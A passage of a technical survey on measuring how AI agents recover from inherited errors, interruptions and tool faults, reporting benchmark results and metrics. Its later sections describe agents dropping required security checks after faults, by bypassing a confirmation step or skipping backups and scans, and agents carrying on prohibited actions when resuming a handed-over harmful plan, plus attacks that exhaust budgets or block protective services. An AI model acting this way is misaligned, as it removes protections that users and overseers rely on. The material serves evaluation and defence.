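| Location of the wrong action | 27% | 16% | 2% | 2% |
| Description of the error and repair guidance | 43% | 27% | 11% | 5% |

GPT-6.1-sol didn't run in AppWorld, so its percentages cover a different mix of errors from those of most other models. But on τ²-bench, all 12 models faced the same 38 errors. Without help, GPT-6.1-sol made eight full recoveries and the other 11 models made none.

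Most models did no better when told which action was wrong, so failing to notice the error can't be their only difficulty. They also have to work out what the action changed and how to reverse it. With guidance, the best model fully recovered in 54% of runs on the τ²-bench and BFCL errors that had a demonstrated repair. Across all three environments, 12 of the 57 repairable errors were never corrected by any model.

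Even a test this careful partly measures ordinary competence. For 18 of the BFCL errors, the researchers replaced the guidance with the exact commands needed for the correction. The share of corrected errors rose by 14.4 points, but the share of full recoveries rose by only 3.3, with a 95% interval that includes zero. Many agents evidently couldn't finish the task after correcting the error. With guidance, Llama-3.3-70B corrected ten errors in τ²-bench but never fully recovered, because it left the user's goal unmet every time. An evaluator needs to report both corrections and full recoveries to show that an agent corrected an error but didn't finish the task.

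### Interrupting a run

An agent may also have to continue a task after an interruption, even though nothing in the environment is wrong. *ContinuityBench* tests this by running an agent without interruption, stopping other runs at controlled points, and letting an agent resume from the partly completed state. The original benchmark's scorer then grades the result. The resuming agent gets one of three levels of information, called handoff levels:

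- h0 gives no information about the earlier work.
- h1 gives a structured summary.
- h2 gives the summary and the full history of actions.

The researchers used tasks from τ-bench, AppWorld and Terminal-Bench, with GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash. Interruption reduced average success from 41.7% to 28.0%, a retained performance of 0.67. The uninterrupted runs are a better control than the one in Recovery-Bench, because the researchers didn't first remove the tasks that a weaker model could solve. The drop still isn't a recovery rate, since some of the interrupted runs would have failed anyway.

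Adding the full history to the summary didn't reliably help. The summary alone did better in 11 of 18 combinations of benchmark, model and interruption. If the two were equally good, the summary alone would do better in at least 11 of 18 comparisons about a quarter of the time, so this is weak evidence for leaving the history out, but better evidence against assuming that a longer record must help. The researchers found that some failures came from "over-steering from richer context", meaning that the extra information pulled the agent in the wrong direction.

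*Handoff Debt* (KC and Budathoki, 2026) found that having the full record of an interrupted run helped coding agents take over the work. KC and Budathoki interrupted Qwen3.6-27B on 75 software tasks after its first edit, its first test result, or its first edit following a failed test. Not every run reached all three points, so this produced 181 starting states. Qwen, Gemma and Devstral models then took over with only the files, a free-form summary, structured notes or the full record.

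| Model taking over | Solved with files only | Solved with full record |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 46.4% | 52.5% |
| Gemma | 42.5% | 49.2% |
| Devstral | 34.3% | 49.2% |

The result probably differs from Letta's because Letta's histories contained only failed attempts, while KC and Budathoki interrupted runs that might have been going well. KC and Budathoki also instructed the new agent to verify the record rather than treat it as fact.

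In 61 of the 181 starting states, Qwen had already solved the problem before the interruption, so an agent that changed nothing would have scored 33.7%, almost as high as Devstral's 34.3%. On the 110 states that still needed work and contained no new damage, the three models solved only 13.6 to 23.6% with the files alone, and 23.6 to 28.2% with the form of history that worked best for each model. Any test that starts from partly completed work should include the score of an agent that does nothing.

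### Making tools fail

A tool fault can block an agent's chosen approach without changing the task or the earlier work. *Hell or High Water* (Wang, Hager and colleagues, 2025) presents 830 database questions, which an agent answers by calling functions from a set of 4,450. Each question has at least two solutions that use different functions. The benchmark can disable the first function the agent calls to solve the question, and the agent then gets a message that the function is unavailable and that it should try another.

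| Model | Correct without faults | Correct with faults | Retained performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 71.4% | 41.1% | 0.58 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 64.1% | 35.3% | 0.55 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 38.9% | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o | 60.5% | 38.4% | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 42.3% | 23.3% | 0.55 |

These models are old by now, but the control experiment remains useful. The agents normally have to search for suitable functions, so the drop could reflect poor searching rather than an inability to change plans. To test this, Wang and colleagues put the necessary functions directly into the prompt, along with varying numbers of irrelevant ones. With only the three relevant functions in the prompt, Qwen 2.5 lost very little accuracy when one of them failed. With 81 functions, its accuracy under faults fell below 40%. Qwen could change plans, but it often failed when it had to pick out the alternative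 from many other functions. In the search version, each model failed to find the right function in more than half of its unsuccessful runs.

The alternative solution might also have been harder than the blocked one, since it combines several functions instead of using one. But Wang and colleagues found that the number of calls in the backup plan did not affect difficulty. They also tested impossible questions, for which only irrelevant functions were available. Llama 3.3 gave up fairly readily, while Qwen 2.5 usually kept trying. An evaluator who tests only solvable tasks would reward Qwen's persistence and miss that it usually continues even when no solution exists.

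*ResiliBench* (Ao, Min and colleagues, 2026) introduced faults at random. It used 5,040 tasks generated from 30 simulated software tools, with a base success rate of 80% per call. The faults included timeouts, rejected inputs and calculation errors, and agents had ten turns to finish. The study mainly compared prompts. Some gave only the essential information, some added advice to reason step by step, and some included the plan that the researchers had calculated was most likely to succeed with unreliable tools. Others included a deliberately flawed plan, for example with steps missing or in the wrong order.

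Across seven models, average success was 51.4% with the essential information, 50.8% with the advice to reason, and 62.1% with the calculated plan. With flawed plans it was 54.3%, slightly higher than with no plan. The flaws affected some models much more than others. GPT-4o-mini fell from 67.7% with the calculated plan to 62.2% with a flawed one, while Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 60.1% to 20.0%.

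These differences usefully measure how much the agents depend on good instructions when tools are unreliable, but they don't measure recovery. In a task with five calls, all five work 33% of the time (0.8⁵), so the success rates mix episodes with and without faults. To test recovery, Ao and colleagues would need to score the episodes with faults separately and run the same tasks with reliable tools.

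### Recovery by type of fault

Zhu and colleagues come closest to measuring a recovery rate for tool faults. They built 400 tasks from 270 simulated tools, covering travel, finance, shopping and other areas. A quarter of the tasks have only one route to the goal, and the rest have alternative routes of increasing complexity. They ran nine models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on every task, both without a fault and with each of four kinds of fault.

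An explicit fault produces an error message, while an implicit fault produces a correctly formatted response with a wrong value, such as a negative number of items in stock. A transient fault affects only the first call to a tool, so the agent can recover by retrying. A permanent fault affects every call to that tool. If several tools can do the same job, the fault affects whichever one the agent calls first, so the agent can't avoid it by chance.

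The recovery rate covers only episodes in which the agent met the fault. It is the share of those episodes in which the agent retried successfully after a transient fault, found another route, or correctly stopped because no route remained. These averages over the nine models come from runs in which the prompt warned that tools might fail and suggested how to respond.

| | Transient fault | Permanent fault |
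|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 81.44% | 38.12% |
| Implicit | 27.69% | 17.58% |

Agents get an error message in both cells of the top row, so the difference between 81.44% and 38.12% comes mainly from what they have to do next. An agent only needs to repeat the call after a transient fault, but after a permanent one it has to recognise that repeating the call is useless, then find a different route or conclude that none exists. A harness that automatically repeated every failed call could handle the transient faults without the model's help, so the 81.44% is a poor measure of a model's ability to form a new plan.

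The two transient rates differ for another reason. A second call fixes the fault in both cases, but after an implicit fault the agent first has to notice that the value is wrong, which lowers the rate by 53.75 points. An average over all four kinds of fault would not show whether an agent needs better checks on its data or better planning.

Scoring must also account for whether a permanent fault leaves the task possible, because the right response depends on it. *Bench2Robust* (2026) defines some scenarios in which a route remains open and others in which every route stays blocked for the whole episode, so the agent should hand over to a person. It also limits how many random faults can occur in a row on the same tool, so that a series of unlucky calls doesn't look like a permanent failure.

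### Recovery and clean performance

Across the studies, an agent's clean success rate (its success rate without faults) is a poor guide to how it will cope when something goes wrong. In *When Tools Fail*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77.00% of tasks without faults but only 49.00% with explicit transient faults. DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed 69.75% without faults and 68.00% with the same faults. Zhu and colleagues also compared six open-weight models of different sizes. For each tenfold increase in size, the clean success rate rose by 17.85 points and the recovery rate by 4.88 points. Size clearly helped recovery less than clean success in this group, though six models from several developers can't establish a general law.

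How well an agent recovers depends partly on its prompt and on software outside the model, so recovery isn't necessarily a separate ability that an agent either has or lacks. A warning in the prompt raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's success with explicit transient faults from 49.00% to 75.50%, close to its success rate without faults. The model could evidently handle these faults but often didn't without the warning. When Sah and colleagues made every tool discard duplicate requests, the recovery rate after lost confirmations rose from 33.20% to 97.24% with the same two models.

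Performing well without faults also helps an agent recover to some extent. In *Hell or High Water*, the models that scored highest and lowest without faults also scored highest and lowest with them. An agent that can't find the right function in normal conditions is unlikely to find a substitute for it.

These studies share too few models to show whether recovery is a single ability. If it were, models that recover well from failed histories should also recover well from interruptions and tool faults, even after allowing for their clean scores. The large differences between kinds of fault within *When Tools Fail* and *UndoBench* make it more likely that recovery draws on several skills, such as noticing a wrong value, checking what has already happened, finding another route and knowing when to stop. An evaluator should therefore report a separate recovery rate for each kind of disturbance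 that matters to the operator.

The original test of the refund agents did not measure how B would handle the 60 errors that A made and B avoided. To find out, the operator could save the state of each of A's 100 episodes immediately after the false number was entered, and restart both agents from there. The operator could then repeat the restarts with the correct number in place and the history otherwise unchanged, to measure how often each agent completes an inherited request when there is nothing to repair. Because B would be continuing a history that A wrote, the operator should also restart both agents from B's 40 errors. If B corrected about 90 of A's 100 errors, its 75% recovery rate in the original test would reflect harder cases rather than a weaker ability to recover.

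## Measuring the time and cost of recovery

A recovery rate depends on how long the evaluator waits. The refund operator allows ten minutes, after which the bank releases the money. Two agents could meet this deadline every time, one in a minute with three model calls and the other in nine minutes with three hundred.

### From the fault to a verified return

Recovery has four phases. Detection ends when the agent, the harness or a person notices that something is wrong. Containment stops the harm from growing, repair corrects it, and verification confirms that the system is back in an acceptable condition. The time to recovery is the sum:

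$$T = T_{\text{detect}} + T_{\text{contain}} + T_{\text{repair}} + T_{\text{verify}}$$

Suppose that a refund agent enters a false account number at noon and later notices the mistake.

| Time | Event | Phase that ends | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00:00 | Agent enters the false number | | |
| 12:06:00 | Agent notices the mismatch | Detection | 6 min |
| 12:06:30 | Agent cancels the pending refund | Containment | 0.5 min |
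| 12:08:00 | Agent restores the true number and issues a new refund | Repair | 1.5 min |
| 12:09:00 | Harness confirms that everything is correct | Verification | 1 min |

The total is nine minutes, just inside the deadline. Halving the repair time would save 45 seconds, while halving the detection time would save three minutes. The money was safe from 12:06:30 because the agent cancelled the refund first. An agent that corrected the record first and cancelled the refund last could take the same nine minutes but come much closer to losing $5,000.

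Containing a failure can be valuable even if it isn't repaired. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, tested a monitor that checks an agent's steps for signs of trouble. When a broken tool left the agent in a loop, retrying returned the same broken result, but the monitor ended all five such runs after 10 steps, down from 30.

Published measures of recovery time start at different points. *MTTR-A* (Or, 2025) adapts an old engineering measure, the mean time to recovery, to systems of several agents. It lists detection as one part of the recovery time, but its formal definition starts timing when the system detects the fault. By that definition, the refund agent recovered in three minutes. *From Detection to Action* (2026), which tests agents that control industrial equipment, allows timing to start at either the fault or its detection.

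Even an evaluator who wants to time recovery from the beginning of a problem may not know when it began. A tool might return an outdated price at step 3, and the agent might first use it at step 9. The evaluator knows when an injected fault occurred, but must read the record of the run to find the step where the agent first relied on it. In *SSCBench* (2026), one of the best automatic checks matched human reviewers' choice of step in only 45 of 88 runs. Recovery times measured from the step such a check identifies could easily be off by several steps.

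Evaluators also need a rule for when recovery ends. *MeshHeal* (2026) describes a network of agents that isolates any member whose work has persistently deteriorated. An isolated agent becomes eligible for a test after every 10 tasks. If it does well, the network puts it under watch, and it returns to normal only after a later good result. This protects the network from an agent that improves briefly and then fails again, but an agent that has recovered after two tasks still has to wait for its test. Evaluators should therefore report verification time separately from repair time, so that readers don't mistake a cautious testing schedule for a slow repair.

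### Seconds, steps and model calls

Evaluators measure these phases in seconds, in agent steps or in calls to the language model.

| Clock | Best use | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds | Deadlines, such as the bank's ten-minute hold | Hardware, provider load or the workflow differs between tests |
| Agent steps | Repeatable comparisons under one harness | Steps differ in length, or the harness makes repairs within a step |
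| Model calls | A first estimate of what the recovery costs | Calls differ in length, or most of the time goes on tools and people |

The time a fault adds to a run depends strongly on the workflow. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) delayed one model call by one second in two systems. In a simple workflow with a planner and a coder, the run took about 1.05 seconds longer. In ChatDev, where many agents exchange messages over several phases, it took about 48 seconds longer. The paper attributes this to the delay's effects on later messages and model calls, though ordinary variation between runs may also contribute. Either way, an evaluator can't assume that a time measured in one system applies to another.

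Counting steps or model calls avoids this problem but can miss the delay that matters. An agent that asks a clerk for approval uses one step, whether the clerk answers in ten seconds or an hour. The harness can also retry a payment for four minutes without the model making any calls.

Recovery times based on simulated delays can look more informative than they are. In 200 recoveries with simulated decision and execution times, Or found a median recovery time of 6.21 seconds. The median was 4.46 seconds for repeating a tool call and 12.22 seconds for getting a person's approval, though few real approvals are that fast. If each of the 21 approvals had taken an hour, the overall median would barely have changed, but the mean would have risen to more than six minutes. The median describes the typical recovery well, but an operator with a deadline also needs to know how long the slowest ones take.

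Or also reports an average of 6.73 seconds of normal operation between faults, and concludes that the system spent about 8% of its time on recovery. But if recoveries last 6.21 seconds, the system spends 6.21 / (6.73 + 6.21), or 48%, of its time recovering. The 8% comes from 1 − 6.21/6.73, which is a lower bound on the share of time spent in normal operation.

### Objectives for time and lost state

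Organisations that plan for computer outages set targets for recovery. The recovery-time objective (RTO) is the longest a system can be unavailable before the effects on other systems and on the organisation's work become unacceptable. The recovery-point objective (RPO) is the point in time to which the organisation must be able to restore its data. NIST's glossary entry *RPO* takes this definition from the *Contingency Planning Guide for Federal Information Systems* (Swanson, Bowen and colleagues, 2010). An organisation with an RPO of one hour, for example, accepts losing up to an hour of data, so it must back up its data at least hourly.

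*IS 0410 DR Capability Considerations*, from CMS, the agency that runs US Medicare, adds two more limits. The work recovery time is the longest that staff may take to verify the system and its data. The maximum tolerable downtime is the longest total outage that the system's owner will accept, so it has to cover both restoring the system and verifying it.

For an agent, the recovery point can be a step instead of a time. If the harness saves the agent's state every ten steps and the agent crashes at step 38, it restarts from step 30 and loses eight steps of work. This may be harmless if the agent was only reading documents. But if it paid a supplier at step 35, the payment has still gone through, and the restored agent has no record of it and may well pay again. An operator could accept losing ten steps of reading but require that every completed payment be recorded.

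To test that requirement, the evaluator has to interrupt the agent after it pays but before it records the payment. A crash at a random step would usually miss such a short interval. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends placing faults in the intervals that a design is meant to protect.

An agent can meet its recovery point objective (RPO) without finishing its work. *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (Bholani, 2026) describes a customer-service workflow that issued a refund and then lost both of its ways to notify the customer, email and text message. The workflow kept the refund record, so it lost no data, but it skipped the notification and reported no error. An evaluator should check both that the records of completed steps survived and that the agent carried out the remaining steps.

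### Runs that never recover

Suppose the refund operator restarts both agents from ten of the hardest saved errors and stops each run after 20 steps. Agent A recovers in six runs, after 2, 3, 3, 4, 5 and 7 steps, and fails to recover in the other four. Agent B recovers in all ten, after 8 steps each time.

| Result | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery rate within 20 steps | 60% | 100% |
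| Mean steps among recovered runs | 4 | 8 |
| Mean steps, with failures charged 20 | 10.4 | 8 |
| Median steps over all ten runs | 6 | 8 |

Among recovered runs, A looks twice as fast as B. This comparison leaves out A's four failures, which are probably its hardest cases, but includes B's results on the same cases. A developer could improve A's mean by making A give up on any error it can't correct within three steps.

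A's four unfinished recovery times are censored, which means that the evaluator knows only that each is longer than 20 steps. Some of these runs might have recovered at step 21 and others never. Charging each of them the full limit gives the restricted mean, where *L* is the limit and $T_i$ the recovery time of run *i*:

$$\bar{T}_L = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \min(T_i, L)$$

For A, this is (24 + 4 × 20) / 10 = 10.4 steps. This is a lower bound on the true mean, because the four runs would have taken longer than 20 steps. It also depends on the limit. A's mean would be 6.4 with a limit of 10, and could be as high as 42.4 with a limit of 100 if the four runs still hadn't recovered, while B's would remain 8. The two agents tie at a limit of 14, so the evaluator's choice of limit can determine which agent scores better.

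For this reason, the recovery rate and the limit must accompany any mean. The median needs less help, since it doesn't depend on the limit as long as more than half of the runs recover, but here it favours A and hides the four failures completely. It is more informative to report the share of runs that have recovered by each step:

| By step | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30% | 0% |
| 5 | 50% | 0% |
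| 7 | 60% | 0% |
| 8 | 60% | 100% |
| 20 | 60% | 100% |

An operator who has to act within seven steps should prefer A, and one who can wait for eight should prefer B. But ten runs per agent is a small sample. If the agents were equally likely to recover within 20 steps, four failures in 20 runs would all fall on the same agent about 9% of the time.

*SatMend* (2026) reports results in this form for agents that repair software on satellites, which are in contact with the ground only part of the time. When the first contact ended after 90 seconds, SatMend had restored 173 faulty applications and a competitor, RepairAgent, had restored 72. After 600 seconds, SatMend had restored 192. It had therefore completed about 90% of its repairs by the end of the first contact, which readers could not tell from the final total alone.

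The same bias affects detection times. One of Dubey's checks tests whether a tool's result has a form that the tool can return. It flagged 218 episodes, 215 of them within one step of the fault. But it caught only 46% of the episodes with corrupted content, so its typical delay across all such episodes is far longer than one step.

If runs end early for reasons unrelated to recovery, evaluators can estimate the recovery rate with the Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard method from medical statistics. At each step where a run recovers, the estimator multiplies the estimated share of runs still unrecovered by the fraction of remaining runs that did not recover at that step. Suppose three of ten runs recover at step 3, the simulator crashes in two others at step 4, and one of the remaining five recovers at step 6. The estimated share still unrecovered is 7/10 × 4/5 = 56%, so the estimated recovery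 rate by step 6 is 44%. Counting the two crashed runs as failures would give 40%, and dropping them would give 50%.

The method assumes that the stopped runs had the same prospects of recovery as the others. This is plausible when a simulator crashes, but not when a harness stops runs for using too many tokens, since those runs were probably less likely to recover. The method also doesn't apply to permanent harm. If the bank has released the money and nobody can get it back, the evaluator knows that the run will never recover and should count it as a failure.

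### ProtocolBench: equal times, unequal service

*ProtocolBench* (Du, Su and colleagues, 2026) compared four protocols, or sets of rules for how agents exchange messages. In one test, eight agents in a ring searched documents for answers to each other's questions. Every two minutes, the researchers shut down three agents, which began trying to reconnect after two seconds. The table gives the recovery time and the share of questions the agents found answers to before and after the shutdown.

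| Protocol | Recovery time | Answers found before | Answers found after | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2A | 8.00 s | 14.74% | 14.57% | 98.9% |
| ACP | 8.05 s | 14.76% | 13.64% | 92.4% |
| ANP | 8.00 s | 14.88% | 12.94% | 87.0% |
| Agora | 8.00 s | 14.91% | 12.12% | 81.3% |

The recovery times are practically identical, but A2A kept almost all of its earlier service while Agora lost nearly a fifth. Timing stopped when the last of the three agents reconnected, and the "after" column covers up to a minute from that moment. If recovery meant finding at least 95% as many answers as before, only A2A would have recovered by then. The recovery time under the other three protocols would be longer than 8 seconds, but the published figures don't show how much longer.

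The equal times may also reflect the test software more than the protocols. The fixed two-second delay accounts for a quarter of the 8 seconds. According to the main text, each protocol used its own methods for retrying and reconnecting, but according to an appendix, the researchers disabled these and handled recovery in a shared layer. If the appendix is right, one would expect nearly identical times.

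Du and colleagues also built a router that chooses a protocol for each job. For this test it chose A2A, and the system recovered in 6.55 seconds, 18% faster than with A2A alone. Both cases used A2A, so the choice of protocol can't explain the gain.

The service figures are rough too, because Du and colleagues encouraged the agents to report even partial finds. They describe the result as a sign of whether communication still works, not of whether the answers are correct. Still, retained service differs enough to show that an evaluator should not treat a reconnected system as recovered.

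### The cost of getting back

Time and cost can diverge because some recoveries take little time but a great deal of effort. *Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System*, the study of household agents in a simulator, measures this effort step by step. Leaving out small constants that prevent division by zero, its formula is

$$C_{\text{rec}} = \frac{1}{W^*} \sum_{t=t_d}^{t_r} \frac{\Delta\tau_t}{\tau^*_t}\, g_t$$

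The sum runs from $t_d$, the first step where the agent leaves its normal course, to $t_r$, the first step where it is back on course. For each step, the formula divides the step's duration $\Delta\tau_t$ by the normal duration $\tau^*_t$ and multiplies the result by $g_t$, the extra effort. It then divides the total by $W^*$, the work that would normally have remained at $t_d$.

The extra effort combines three kinds of excess over normal episodes at a similar stage: planning and perception, movement and retries, and lost progress and risk. For each quantity *x* with a normal level $\bar{x}$, the excess is $\max(0, x - \bar{x})/\bar{x}$, so an agent gets no credit for using less than normal. The researchers adjust each kind for how much it usually varies and combine the three as a root mean square:

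$$g_t = \sqrt{\frac{g_{\text{plan}}^2 + g_{\text{move}}^2 + g_{\text{risk}}^2}{3}}$$

Suppose that 10 units of work remain and the recovery takes two steps, each twice as long as normal, with extra efforts of 3 and 1. The cost is (2 × 3 + 2 × 1) / 10 = 0.8. If only 5 units of work remained, the cost of the same recovery would be 1.6. A disturbance late in a task therefore has a higher measured cost, even if the agent recovers in the same way.

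Reflexion and CoPAL, the two methods with nearly equal success rates, had recovery costs of 57.3 and 11.9. But CoPAL used more simulated steps in total, 4,846 against 4,390, so an operator who pays for every step might prefer Reflexion.

ReAct had the lowest recovery cost, 6.5, but completed only 38.5% of its tasks. The formula needs a step $t_r$ at which the agent is back on course, so it gives no value for an episode in which the agent never recovers. If the average omits such episodes, a method can have a low recovery cost because it recovers only from easy disturbances, just as agent A looked fast. Recovery cost, like recovery time, therefore needs to be reported with the recovery rate.

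The study also tested three changes to one of its systems, and they didn't always affect time and cost in the same direction. A change meant to speed up recovery shortened the recovery period by 24% and reduced its cost by 43%. Another, meant to make the agent's behaviour more consistent, lengthened the period by 14% but reduced the cost by 16%. An evaluator who measured only time would have concluded that this change made recovery worse.

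A simpler measure is the total number of extra model calls divided by the number of recoveries. Dubey took 55 episodes with wrong answers, returned each agent to the last step where it had gathered facts, and let it try again.

| What the agent received | Recovery rate | Model calls per recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16% | 14.7 |
| A general instruction to check its work | 36% | 5.8 |
| The name of the check that failed | 45% | 6.4 |
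| The full finding, with values | 36% | 8.1 |

Multiplying the two columns gives about 2.4 calls per attempt with nothing new and 2.9 with the name of the failed check. The attempts with nothing new used slightly fewer calls, but so few of them succeeded that each recovery took more than twice as many calls. Calls per recovery includes the calls made in failed attempts, so an agent can't improve its score by giving up on hard cases unless doing so saves calls.

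### Budgets for retries

An agent can recover quickly and still use a lot of resources, and a deadline alone doesn't limit how much it uses before then. Bholani reports speed and the number of model calls for three designs, but measured only the calls. In ReAct, the model reasons about every decision. The static workflow follows fixed rules, with a fallback for each single failure. Bholani's router keeps a map of the available tools, calculates the cheapest route that avoids any broken ones, and calls the model only if no route is left.

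| Figure | Source |
|---|---|
| 9 model calls with the router and 123 with ReAct, over 19 scenarios | Counted, with simulated tools and a scripted model |
| 13 recoveries by the router without the model | Counted in the same runs |
| 3 silent failures in the static workflow | Counted in the same runs |
| 1 to 2.5 seconds per recovery with ReAct | Calculated from 3 to 5 calls at 0.3 to 0.5 seconds each |
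| 17 minutes of recovery a day with ReAct | Calculated for 10,000 tasks, with 5% failures and 2 seconds each |

The call counts don't support the calculated times. ReAct's 123 calls include all its ordinary decisions, even in scenarios without a fault. In the customer-service scenarios, it made four calls when nothing failed and five when the email tool failed, so the failure added one call. At one extra call per failure and 0.3 to 0.5 seconds per call, the daily total would be about 2.5 to 4 minutes instead of 17. The router's recovery time of under a millisecond covers only calculating a new route. If the harness waits 30 seconds before it treats a tool as broken, recovery takes more than 30 seconds with either design.

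Budgets matter most when an attacker causes the failures. *Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) considers attackers who try to make an agent waste money, for example by returning false errors so that it keeps retrying. If a harness allows three retries at each of 20 steps, such an attacker can cause 60 retries. Chen, Lyu and colleagues instead reserve a fixed share of each run's tokens for recovery and limit the number of recovery attempts across the whole run. Neither a restart nor a successful recovery resets this budget.

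The following results come from testing the system with Qwen3.8-Flash on τ²-bench. The recovery rate covers subtasks that the system interrupted and then allowed to retry.

| Attack | Subtasks recovered | Recovery pool used | Task success with recovery | Task success without recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant text that stays in the model's input | 77% | 39% | 58% | 21% |
| Oversized tool outputs | 81% | 19% | 64% | 23% |
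| Repeated false errors | 59% | 32% | 55% | 31% |

The pool figures are averages over all runs, so some runs may have used up their pool while others never used it. The large gains in task success also need careful interpretation, because the system interrupts subtasks that exceed their token limit, and the recovery is partly repairing the effect of the defence itself.

Comparing the system with an agent that has no such limits avoids this problem. At the highest intensity of the first attack, the unlimited agent completed 57% of tasks with an average of 274,700 tokens per task, and the limited one completed 43% with 212,800. The limits therefore did not reduce token use per completed task, which was about 482,000 without them and 495,000 with them. Against the largest tool outputs, the limits reduced token use by 77% and task success by only 3 points. Whether such limits are worthwhile therefore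 depends on the attack the operator expects.

The refund operator can base the agent's budget on the cost of the alternative. Once the agent has cancelled a false refund, a clerk can finish the job for $20. If another attempt by the agent costs $1, it is worth making only if it has more than a 5% chance of saving the clerk's work and enough of the ten minutes remains. Until the refund is cancelled, $5,000 is at stake, so the harness should cancel it before letting the agent spend its budget.

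## Checking that recovery restores safety

Suppose a refund agent must ask the bank to confirm that an account belongs to the customer before it sends a payment. The confirmation service goes down during a request, and the harness restarts the agent from its last saved state. The service is still down, so the agent sends the refund through an older payment tool that doesn't require confirmation. The customer gets the right amount in the right account, well within ten minutes. The agent has finished its task, but it has stopped using the check that would catch a false account number.

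An evaluator can ask about four kinds of recovery here, and the answers differ:

| What should recover | Condition | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| The task | The user's request is complete | Yes |
| The agent's internal state | Its history, plan and memory are intact | Yes |
| The outside world | Records, money and messages are as they would be without the fault | Yes |
| The protections | Every check, limit and approval rule from before the fault applies again | No |

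*Revisable by Design* (2026) explains why the second and third can differ. A harness can always cut the agent's history back to an earlier point, because the history is only data, but it can reverse only some of the agent's actions in the world. The protections need a separate test because their absence often has no visible effect until the next attack or mistake.

Automatic judges of recovery can easily miss the loss of a protection. *Sentry* (2026), a system that repairs failing agents during a run, uses a language model to judge whether each repair worked. The model is instructed to count a failure as resolved if the agent stops the faulty behaviour and resumes valid progress on the task. A refund agent that stopped retrying the confirmation and switched to the older tool might well pass, unless the judge had information that a valid payment requires confirmation.

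### When a protective step fails

*The Detour Is the Danger* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents drop a protection in this way. In each of its 12 tasks, an agent had to back up a file before changing it, scan a document before uploading it, or validate access before querying a database. Seven models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba attempted each task with all services working, with random faults, and with faults aimed at the protective step, making 756 runs in total. The researchers judged the results from the actual files, uploads and queries, not the agents' own reports.

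| Condition | Runs that ended normally | Protection missing for any reason | Protection lost after a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| All services working | 251 | 33.5% | – |
| Random faults | 247 | 37.2% | 3.6% |
| Faults in the protective step | 249 | 49.4% | 16.5% |

The last column covers 50 runs with security failures, 9 with random faults and 41 with targeted ones. The agent still completed the task in 39 of them, so a scorer that checked only for completion would have counted 78% of these failures as successes. The agents didn't encounter the two kinds of fault equally often, which explains part of the gap between them.

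The last column is also misleading on its own. GPT-4.1 mini never lost a protection after a fault, but in 25 of its 36 runs with targeted faults it had skipped the protection from the start. DeepSeek Flash kept the protection in all 36 of its runs. Both models have a downgrade rate of zero because the rate doesn't count protections that were skipped from the start. Evaluators therefore need the third column as well, including the runs without faults.

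An attacker could cause these failures without planting any instructions. Ma and colleagues give the example of a scanning service that several applications share. An attacker can use up the shared request allowance so that the agent's scan fails while the upload service keeps working. A prompt injection filter would not block this attack, so testing an agent with broken tools also tests its security.

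A second experiment, with four models and 1,296 runs, varied how often the protective step failed, how the tool described the failure, and whether the agent could verify a signed record of the result. Clearer descriptions of the failure made little difference. Agents lost the protection in 30% of runs when the tool reported an explicit failure, 31% when it reported an incomplete result and 34% when it reported an unknown one. Repeated failures made some models more likely to lose the protection. DeepSeek V4 Pro lost it in 7 of 36 runs after one failure and in 20 of 36 after up to three, while Qwen Plus showed no such increase.

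In 68 executions, agents kept planning unprotected operations after the verification tool had correctly reported that the protection was not in place. Without a total for comparison, this count doesn't show how often agents ignore such feedback, but it does show that not knowing about the failure isn't the only cause of unprotected plans. Signed evidence helped some models more than others. When the result was unknown, DeepSeek Flash lost the protection in 6 of 36 runs without signed evidence and in none with it, while GPT-4o mini lost it about as often either way.

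The more dependable remedy is for the harness to refuse the operation. In a third experiment, with 864 runs, Ma and colleagues compared undefended agents with agents whose harness allowed a sensitive operation only if the required protection was currently in force. All 97 losses of protection occurred among the undefended agents. A harness that controls every route to an operation should prevent all such losses, so its effect on task completion is more informative. When the protective service failed, GPT-4o mini completed 9 of 35 tasks if the harness only blocked unsafe operations, and 21 of 33 if it also explained how to restore the protection by another route.

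The best single measure from this work is protected completion, the share of runs in which the agent finishes the task with every required protection in place. Among the undefended agents facing faults, DeepSeek V4 Pro completed all 36 tasks, but only 19 with every protection in place, and Qwen Plus completed 30, but only 7 with every protection in place. Stopping still counts as correct if no safe route remains.

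### Resuming harmful work

A restarted agent usually receives a record of the earlier work, which may include a harmful plan already under way. Developers often test whether a model refuses a harmful request, but these tests don't establish whether it would stop partway through carrying one out.

*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) compared the two situations using a benchmark called RogueHandoff-20. Its 20 scenarios cover work such as refunds, medical communication and software releases. Each scenario has one tool that makes a prohibited change and another that completes the job safely. In the direct condition, the model under test received the harmful request. In the resumed condition, a version of Qwen with weakened refusals had already accepted the same request, looked up the relevant facts and proposed the prohibited action, which had not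 yet run. The model under test then received a record of this work, presented as its own, with the instruction "Continue". The benchmark used a protected log to count only the prohibited changes that the model under test went on to make.

| Model | Harm in normal tasks | Harm after a direct request | Harm after resuming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
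| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

Each percentage comes from 20 scenarios run once, so small differences are weak evidence of a real change. Qwen's increase of five points reflects two scenarios that became harmful and one that became safe. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's increase is much stronger evidence, because nine scenarios became harmful and none became safe. If changes in either direction were equally likely, all nine would go the same way about 0.4% of the time.

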